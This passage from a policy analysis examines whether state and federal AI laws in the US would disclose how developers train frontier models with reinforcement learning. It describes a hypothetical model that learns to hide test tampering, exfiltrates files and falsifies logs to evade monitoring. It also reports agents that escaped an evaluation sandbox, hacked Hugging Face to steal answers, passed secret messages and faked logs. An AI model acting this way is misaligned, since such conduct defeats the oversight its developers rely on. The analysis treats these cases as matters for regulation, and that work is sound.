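A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

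Neither training compute nor training method is on the list. Model C's developer could publish this, together with its web address and contact form:

> We released Model C on 1 March 2027. It produces text in 40 languages and is intended for software development and general assistance. Users may not use it to build weapons or attack computer systems. We assessed whether Model C could help experts build weapons, and whether it could carry out cyberattacks unsupervised or evade our control. It stayed below the thresholds in our framework. An outside evaluator repeated the cyberattack tests. Our safety committee reviewed all the results before release, as our framework requires.

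If all of that is true, the report is complete. A reader could infer that training took more than 10^26 operations, because the developer would not otherwise have to publish the report, but could infer nothing else about training. California's law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but does not require it, and New York left that provision out of its law.

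RL is most likely to appear in a report under the steps the developer took to follow its framework. If the developer committed in its framework to searching every RL task for loopholes, the report would have to summarise that search.

### The published safety framework

Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, three of which come close to covering RL: how the developer applies mitigations, how it manages risk from using models internally (including the risk that a model gets around oversight), and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

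That third topic matters when a developer does more RL on a released model, because the developer chooses what counts as a substantial modification. Model C's developer could decide that any further training above 5 percent of the original compute qualifies. Or it could look only at benchmark scores, in which case a large amount of extra RL would not require a new report as long as the scores barely changed.

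A framework could cover all ten topics truthfully without mentioning RL, and the required level of detail is unclear. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which is not a demanding standard. New York's wording is a little stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while in California they must describe how they approach it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the level of detail among the choices California makes as it starts to apply the law.

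A large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, which usefully makes the framework's voluntary promises about RL enforceable. If Model C's developer had promised never to penalise written reasoning, a single training run that did so could lead to a legal penalty. Unfortunately, this also gives the company a reason to remove the promise. A developer can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

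### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In California, the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a portal that accepts two kinds of confidential filing: these summaries and incident reports. In New York, the summaries will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

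California and New York go further than the EU's Code of Practice on models that a developer keeps in-house. The Code requires no Model Report on such a model, but a large frontier developer would still have to give California a summary of any risk assessment it had made of the model.

The word "any" weakens the requirement. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has an incentive to assess less. A company could not easily skip the assessment entirely, because the framework must explain how the developer assesses internal risk. But it can choose a minimal assessment, which is unlikely to examine reward design.

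Like a Model Report, a truthful summary could omit RL if the developer's case for safety doesn't depend on how it trained the model. Even if the case does depend on training, the state receives only a summary, and neither law requires the detailed justification that the Code requires.

The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer can set in California but New York's office must agree to. New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows California's agencies to pass on incident and whistleblower reports, but has no such provision for the summaries.

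### Incident reports

Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

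The fourth is the closest either law comes to requiring a report on scheming, and RL could easily be the cause of such an incident. Suppose Model C's developer reused Model A's scoring rule for coding tasks, under which the model lost 0.5 when a monitoring model *detected* it tampering with tests. Tampering that the monitor missed cost nothing, so Model C might learn to hide it. If Model C later hid something more serious, its developer could file this report:

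> **Date:** 3 March 2027.\
> **Why it qualifies:** Model C deceived us to get around our monitoring. We were not testing for this behavior, and it shows a materially increased risk that the model could evade our control.\
> **What happened:** While working on our internal software, Model C copied files to an outside server and edited its activity log so that our monitor would not detect the copying.\
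> **Internal use:** Yes.

Each state's reporting system has to include those four items. The report omits the scoring rule that taught Model C to avoid detection, and neither law requires an explanation of the cause. The EU Code requires signatories to analyse the root cause of a serious incident. In California and New York, a developer that later works out the cause "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

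### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The first three categories in the definition did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. On the fourth, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although deception is hard to define. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but not a real attack on another company, so the exception for evaluations probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach fell far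 short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, agreed, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Later that month, an independent report by the research group METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. It is hard to see faked logs as anything other than deception of the developer. The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, and there is now a reasonable case that the incident meets it, because about 700 agents joined an attack that no human had ordered and the law lists an unsupervised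 cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. Whether the incident had to be reported therefore seems a closer question than Snow's answer suggested.

Still, the required report would have given California less information than OpenAI published voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list questions that even OpenAI's account left unanswered, including what prompts and incentives the agents had been given. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that reinforcement learning was "the exact issue that caused" the incident. California could not check his claim using anything SB 53 requires OpenAI to file, although agents that break into a company to steal test answers look like an extreme case of reward hacking.

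### Redactions and misleading statements

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law expressly gives a regulator the right to read the unredacted text, though an attorney general could try to subpoena it.

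The redaction rules matter less for RL because a developer has to explain a redaction but doesn't have to explain leaving out information that was never required. The simplest way to keep a reward design secret is therefore to leave it out.

The ban on misleading statements is more useful. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. If Model C's developer penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating and then wrote, "We read the model's reasoning, which reliably shows us what it intends", that statement would probably be misleading. The developer might still escape liability, because both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would be much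 harder to claim if the developer's own researchers had warned that the penalty made the reasoning unreliable.

A developer that said nothing about reasoning would not violate the ban, which applies only to statements. New York's earlier version also covered materially misleading omissions, according to the National Law Review. Under that version, the state would have had a better argument against a developer that praised the monitoring in its report and knowingly left out the penalty.

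### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent.

The penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under either clause if it fails to do so. Private citizens and groups cannot sue under New York's law, and only the attorney general can recover California's penalty.

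### Could an employee report a worrying reward design?

If someone at the company reports that Model C's scoring rule penalized tampering only when a monitor detected it, whether SB 53 protects them depends on their job, what they have reason to believe and whom they tell.

SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for deception would qualify. An engineer who writes coding tasks for RL probably would not, although one whose duties included catching tampering could argue otherwise. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

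The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The scoring rule alone would probably not be enough, because many steps separate tampering with software tests from a disaster that kills more than 50 people. Adding logs of Model C hiding its actions during real work would make the evidence much stronger, because the law lists evading the developer's control as one of the ways a model could cause such a disaster.

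The second is that the developer has violated SB 53. The scoring rule is legal, but it could be evidence of a violation. If the developer had published a claim that it trains its models never to evade monitoring, the rule might show that the claim was misleading.

A covered employee can take either concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The developer can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent this. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, and the developer must give them monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing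 evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Employees not covered by SB 53 can still report violations of it under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The RL engineer could therefore report the misleading claim with some protection. If the company had made no such claim, the dangerous design would have broken no rule, and SB 53 protects only covered employees for reporting it. This is a serious gap, because the people who build the tasks and graders know the most about what a model was rewarded for.

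New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section. It leaves rights under other laws intact, so employees there depend on the state's general protections.

### Where New York's law differs

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives confidential filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
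| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
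| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No |
| Who can add reporting requirements | The legislature | The office, by regulation |

New York would receive incident reports sooner under its shorter deadline, but they would not contain more information about training. A developer is unlikely to have traced a model's behaviour to its reward design within three days, and the law does not require a later explanation.

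The last row matters most for RL. Section 1429 allows New York's office to adopt rules to implement the Act. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The section's three examples are information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. The list is expressly not exhaustive, so the office could propose that large frontier developers report RL compute, task lengths and grading methods.

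The power to "consider" requirements seems to include the power to impose them, because considering requirements that the office could never adopt would be pointless. A developer would have a stronger objection that none of the examples resembles a description of training. Even so, the Act's stated purpose favours the office, because the legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" that give the government timely and accurate information. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also describes the rulemaking authority as broad.

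Section 1428 may offer a second way to get information about RL. A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, one of whom must handle questions from the office. It must also contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, that would let the office add a question about RL. A court might instead limit the office to the kind of company details already listed, and a statement filed every two years wouldn't cover most new models anyway.

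By early December 2026, the office had apparently not adopted any rule that adds a reporting requirement. From January 2028, the Act requires the office to publish a report that includes any recommended changes to the law. The office could adopt a rule under section 1429 sooner, unless federal law overrides it.

### What the June 2025 version would have added

The version of RAISE that the legislature first passed would have required a large developer to publish a "safety and security protocol" instead of the framework and transparency report. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the two approaches overlap, but the framework places more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk.

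Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also describes a yearly audit by an independent third party. The developer would have published a redacted summary and sent it to the state. New York could have learned more about training from this audit than from anything in the amended Act, but only if the developer had made a promise about RL. To check that promise, the auditor would have had to look at how the developer actually ran RL.

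The earlier list of incidents was wider too. According to the National Law Review, it included the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model and "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". A group of agents breaking out of a sealed test environment fits that last description far better than it fits the current definition.

Hochul objected that the original bill dealt with large-scale models "without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine reports. In a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, she said the amended version builds on California's framework and creates "a unified benchmark" for leading technology states. The shared text makes compliance cheaper, since one transparency report can serve both states, but New York also copied California's omission of training methods.

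California had made a similar compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Its successor, SB 53, does not require them. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, also called the veto a mistake, saying governments should plan for attacks before they happen. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the breach it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened.

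### Enforcement and proposed changes in 2026

In February, a watchdog group made the first public allegation under SB 53, accusing OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model without following its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows how much depends on the wording a company chooses for its own framework, and a vague promise about RL would be just as hard to enforce.

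In the same month, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The Hugging Face breach gave the programme a much larger case. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed on 15 November, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

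The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as its legal grounds on the first page, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while experimenting with and training its models, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Four nonprofits had sued five AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law three days earlier, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

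The state's lawsuit could reveal more about RL than SB 53 has. Each party can demand relevant documents from the other, and records of what OpenAI rewarded its agents for are plausibly relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable. But California would get those records after an attack and from only one company, and a court might keep them confidential.

It isn't clear how well developers are complying with the routine duties. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Two annual reports due to start in January 2027 might make this a little clearer. One will give an anonymised summary of the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, and the other will do the same for the whistleblower reports that the attorney general has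 reviewed.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the law to cover the monitoring of models before release. That change would address how a company monitors its agents, not what it rewards them for. By mid-September, Newsom had signed other bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*), but SB 53 appears to have come through the session unchanged.

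The law requires a yearly review, but the review is too narrow to fix the law's omission of RL. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page explains that the department will recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It could suggest a different compute threshold, or one that depends on RL, but it has no mandate to recommend changes to what developers must report.

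### The five questions in each state

These are the answers that each state could expect from a developer that files truthful reports and volunteers nothing:

| Question | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total training compute | No figure, only that it exceeded 10^26 operations. | The same. |
| 2. Compute spent on RL | No. | No, unless the office adds a requirement. |
| 3. Kinds and lengths of RL tasks | No, unless the developer's risk assessment relies on them. | The same, unless the office adds a requirement. |
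| 4. What was rewarded and how it was graded | No, unless the developer's framework covers it. A covered employee could report a dangerous design. | No, with the same exception for frameworks. The office could add a requirement. |
| 5. Whether the written reasoning was rewarded or penalised | No, but a developer that claims the reasoning is reliable may not mislead people about it. | The same, and the office could require an answer. |

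## United States federal rules: the 2023 order, the 2024 proposal and the bills of 2026

California and New York let developers decide whether to disclose anything about reinforcement learning. Before either state passed its law, the federal government came closer to asking about it directly. Under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department surveyed developers about their training and proposed to question them every quarter. President Donald Trump ended that effort in January 2025, and no federal rule now requires developers to report on training. The government relies on voluntary agreements instead. The bills before Congress deal mainly with risk assessments, outside checks and the power to block dangerous models.

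### The reporting duty in the 2023 order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One example in the definition is a model that helps evade human control through deception, which is close to scheming.

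The order called for information on three subjects:

- ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing these models, including how the company protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws) and the measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives

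The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California and New York later chose the 10^26 threshold too.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed the European Commission uses in its example. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. From these reports, the government would have learned which companies could train a model above the threshold and roughly how fast, but not how they divided their chips between pretraining and RL.

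Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the 2023 order, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported. This law lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. Because the order instructed the Secretary of Commerce, companies did not have to report anything until the department asked.

### What companies reported in 2024

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regularly surveys defence-related industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule the bureau proposed that September, mentions the survey but gives no results. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing companies'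 answers to such surveys unless the President decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. The public therefore doesn't know whether any company described its reinforcement learning.

The answers probably concerned plans more than finished models. In September 2024, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and noted that 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed.

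### How the 2024 proposal would have worked

The bureau wanted to replace the single survey with a quarterly cycle:

1. **Notice.** On 15 January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it was working on or planned within six months.
2. **Questions.** The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer all of them.
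3. **Follow-up.** The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one.
4. **Quiet quarters.** A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the three subjects in the order and a fourth, open category. The fourth category covered other information about the models' safety and reliability, and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

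### Could the bureau have asked about RL before it began?

The wording of the 2024 proposal suggests that its reporting requirements would cover reinforcement learning (RL). The bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave RL from human feedback as an example. "Any ongoing or planned activities related to training" would therefore include planned RL, and the compute, tasks and grading used in RL all seem clearly related to training. In explaining why it needed the rule, the bureau also wrote that the government needs information about how companies are training models "to respond to different kinds of inputs", which is a fair description of reward design.

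The wording of the first subject specifically mentions protecting the training process, but presents those protections as one part of a broader subject. A developer might still have argued that the subject was mainly about security. If that argument had succeeded, the bureau could have asked the same questions under safety and reliability, because a model that has learned to rewrite its own tests is unreliable, which would matter to a defence contractor using it to write flight software.

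The timing would have worked too. Take Model C, the invented model with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 8 × 10^25 FLOP of RL. Suppose the rule had taken effect, and the developer pretrained the model from August to October 2026 and did the RL from November to January. If the bureau sent its questions a week after each notice, the cycle would have looked like this:

| Notice | Stage of training | What the bureau could have learned about RL |
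|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026 | Pretraining planned for August | Early intentions, if the developer had any |
| 15 July 2026 | Pretraining about to start | Planned compute, tasks and grading, about ten weeks before RL |
| 15 October 2026 | RL two weeks away | A nearly final design, though the answers would arrive after RL had started |
| 15 January 2027 | RL almost finished | Actual compute, and any changes to the tasks or rewards |

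The European notification can also arrive before RL starts, but it covers only total compute. The American process would have let officials compare a developer's plan with what it actually did. If a developer had planned to spend 5 percent of its compute on RL but spent 25 percent, officials would have seen the difference in the January answers.

The bureau was also freer to request information than the AI Office, which normally has to tie each request to one developer's compliance. It could have sent the same questionnaire to every company above the threshold, without suspecting any of wrongdoing, and used the answers to see whether RL was growing across the industry.

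The proposal required a company to notify the bureau of a "training run" above 10^26 operations but didn't make clear whether pretraining and RL counted as one run or two. The definition supports either reading, because it treats both stages as training but also refers to "any process" by which a model learns. If RL counted as a separate run, Model C's RL run would have fallen below the threshold. With pretraining finished, the developer could have answered the January notice by confirming that it had no activities to report, just when the RL figures were becoming available. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of RL might never have triggered a notice. California and New York avoided this by adding RL compute to that of the original training run.

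The other weakness was that nothing obliged the bureau to ask about RL. The bureau estimated that the survey would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Across 15 companies, that comes to about 330 hours each, or about 80 per quarter. In that time, a company could easily report its RL compute, describe its main rewards and answer questions about security and red-teaming, but it could not review millions of rollouts. The estimate suggests that officials expected written summaries, which would have answered questions 2 and 3 well and question 4 only in outline.

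### Objections and legal doubts

The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the information, and where to set the thresholds. Storage was the most awkward issue, because the bureau described the information as "extremely sensitive" but planned to receive the quarterly notices by email. A description of a company's graders and RL tasks would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and an office holding these descriptions from every leading company would be an obvious target. Rohin Shah's worry about leaks applies more strongly here than to one auditor visiting one company. The bureau could have reduced the risk by collecting figures and short descriptions centrally and inspecting scoring code only at the company.

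The legal doubts concerned the order's basis in the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about national defence. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasts that basis with the worries behind the order, which included discrimination and job losses. The Act allows the President to require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" for administering it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A company could have argued that a permanent system for monitoring AI safety goes well beyond such a study.

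The bureau had anticipated that argument, pointing out that manufacturers already use AI in military aircraft, missile launchers and signals intelligence, and that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities that adversaries might exploit. The Act mentions requiring reports and recordkeeping, which suggests that Congress intended more than occasional surveys.

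On that basis, questions about compute and clusters look fairly safe legally, because they measure industrial capacity. To justify questions about rewards, the government would also have to argue that what a model was rewarded for affects whether the armed forces can rely on it. That argument seems reasonable for coding tasks but harder to make for something like the tone of a chatbot's conversations. No court had to decide the issue, because the government dropped the policy first.

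### What happened after January 2025

Trump revoked the order through another executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service records. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) later said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The Commerce Department had not finalized its proposal, so quarterly reporting never started. The revocation also ended the instruction to collect reports, and neither document now imposes any duty.

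The bureau drew its authority to run surveys from the Defense Production Act, under powers the President had delegated through an older executive order. As long as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force, a future president could order a similar survey without new legislation and could include a question about RL from the start.

### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

The current administration prefers voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. The order calls for a classified process to test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says participating companies may face more probing questions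 about model architecture, training data and red-teaming. An official could treat RL tasks as training data and ask about them, but a company can decline to take part in the review.

Outsiders can't tell what the government asks in these reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework behind the reviews. The reviews may be producing useful information about reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't rely on their doing so.

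On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

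The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies then agreed to these, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

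None of these commitments mentions training compute or training methods. The auditors are the most promising part for RL, because a good auditor would want to know whether a model had learned to deceive its overseers and would ask how the developer trained it. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who found a dangerous scoring rule would help the government only if the government learned of the finding.

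If a company's roadmap listed a rule against penalising written reasoning among its technical controls, the company's announcement would partly answer question 5 for outsiders. But the company could just as well limit the roadmap to cybersecurity and access controls.

A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that voluntary transparency would remain inadequate without binding federal standards. The signatories wanted mandatory, independent audits. The accord, signed two weeks later, provides for audits but does not require them.

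### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered several bills that would create binding duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

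The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has much in common with the California and New York laws. It uses the 10^26 threshold and counts RL toward it. When a developer deploys a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on much the same subjects as those two states require. Neither this report nor the yearly disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, has to include training compute or training methods.

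The bill might not require a new report after more RL. A developer must publish one for a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. If Model C's developer used another 5 × 10^25 operations for RL and offered the result through the same product, it could argue that only the training had changed. But the bill's definition of a frontier model refers to "reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that RL is a substantial modification. The Commerce Department would have to settle the question by regulation.

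Federal incident reports would be more informative than the state versions. Loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody died or was injured. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape and the Hugging Face breach, whatever one thinks about deception or catastrophic risk. The department could also issue regulations requiring more information in these reports, such as what the developer had rewarded the model for, which neither state requires.

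**Outside verification.** The department would license private organisations to assess the largest developers, and these assessments would be the best source of information about RL. A developer that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years (a "very large frontier developer") would have to hire one of these organisations to assess it at least every six months. The assessments would include the risks of models the developer uses only internally.

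The verifier could have access to staff, systems and unredacted records as far as "reasonably necessary" for its work. Unlike the European rules on access to models, this wording does not appear to cover only the finished model, so the verifier could also examine scoring code, training logs and stored rollouts. The department could then obtain the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials on request.

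For Model C, the verifier might notice that the model hides its actions more often than its predecessor did. The verifier could then ask for the scoring code, find that the model lost points only when a monitor *detected* tampering, and describe the problem in its report. The department could request the code after reading the report. The code would give a federal regulator a full answer to question 4 for one kind of task. If the verifier had tested only the finished model, it would have no supporting materials on RL for the department to request.

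The department would set minimum requirements for these assessments, so it could reduce that risk without a change to the bill. It could require every verifier to record RL compute, task length and grading method. Companies would have reason to cooperate, since refusing a verifier access could cost them up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

A separate yearly audit would cover more companies in less depth. It would check only whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety framework, so the auditor would look at reinforcement learning mainly when the framework included a commitment about it.

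The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally also cover any version the developer made through further reinforcement learning. Officials could use this power to stop a dangerous training run only if they knew about the run.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive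 and would set no binding federal safety standards.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate it. Requiring approval gives regulators leverage that a reporting duty does not. If an application described RL as vaguely as the minimal European entry for Model A, they could withhold approval until the developer provided a better description. But a licensing system can also rely entirely on tests of the finished model, and those tests are least reliable for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being observed.

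The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. If the evaluators could also talk to the people who run RL, they could learn about an unusual reward design without knowing in advance which question to ask. That would address the main weakness of the European system.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to specify and respect limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include RL compute. To enforce a limit on RL compute, CAISI would have to define what counts as RL compute and obtain the figures, which would also answer question 2. If CAISI limited only total compute, a developer could still raise RL's share from 2.5 percent to 25 percent without exceeding the limit, as the comparison of Models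 A and B shows.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, by which time developers might have trained several more generations of models. The draft has one Republican backer, Maloy. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft appeared, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

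### Would federal law override the states?

A federal law could also reduce the information available by blocking state rules. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered officials to recommend legislation overriding state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a plan to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

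Congress has moved away from that position over the past six months. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After criticism, the sponsors narrowed the override in the July bill to the catastrophic-risk issues the bill addressed, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. PolicyRisk's analysis lists three areas where states could no longer impose new obligations on developers: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. None of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws.

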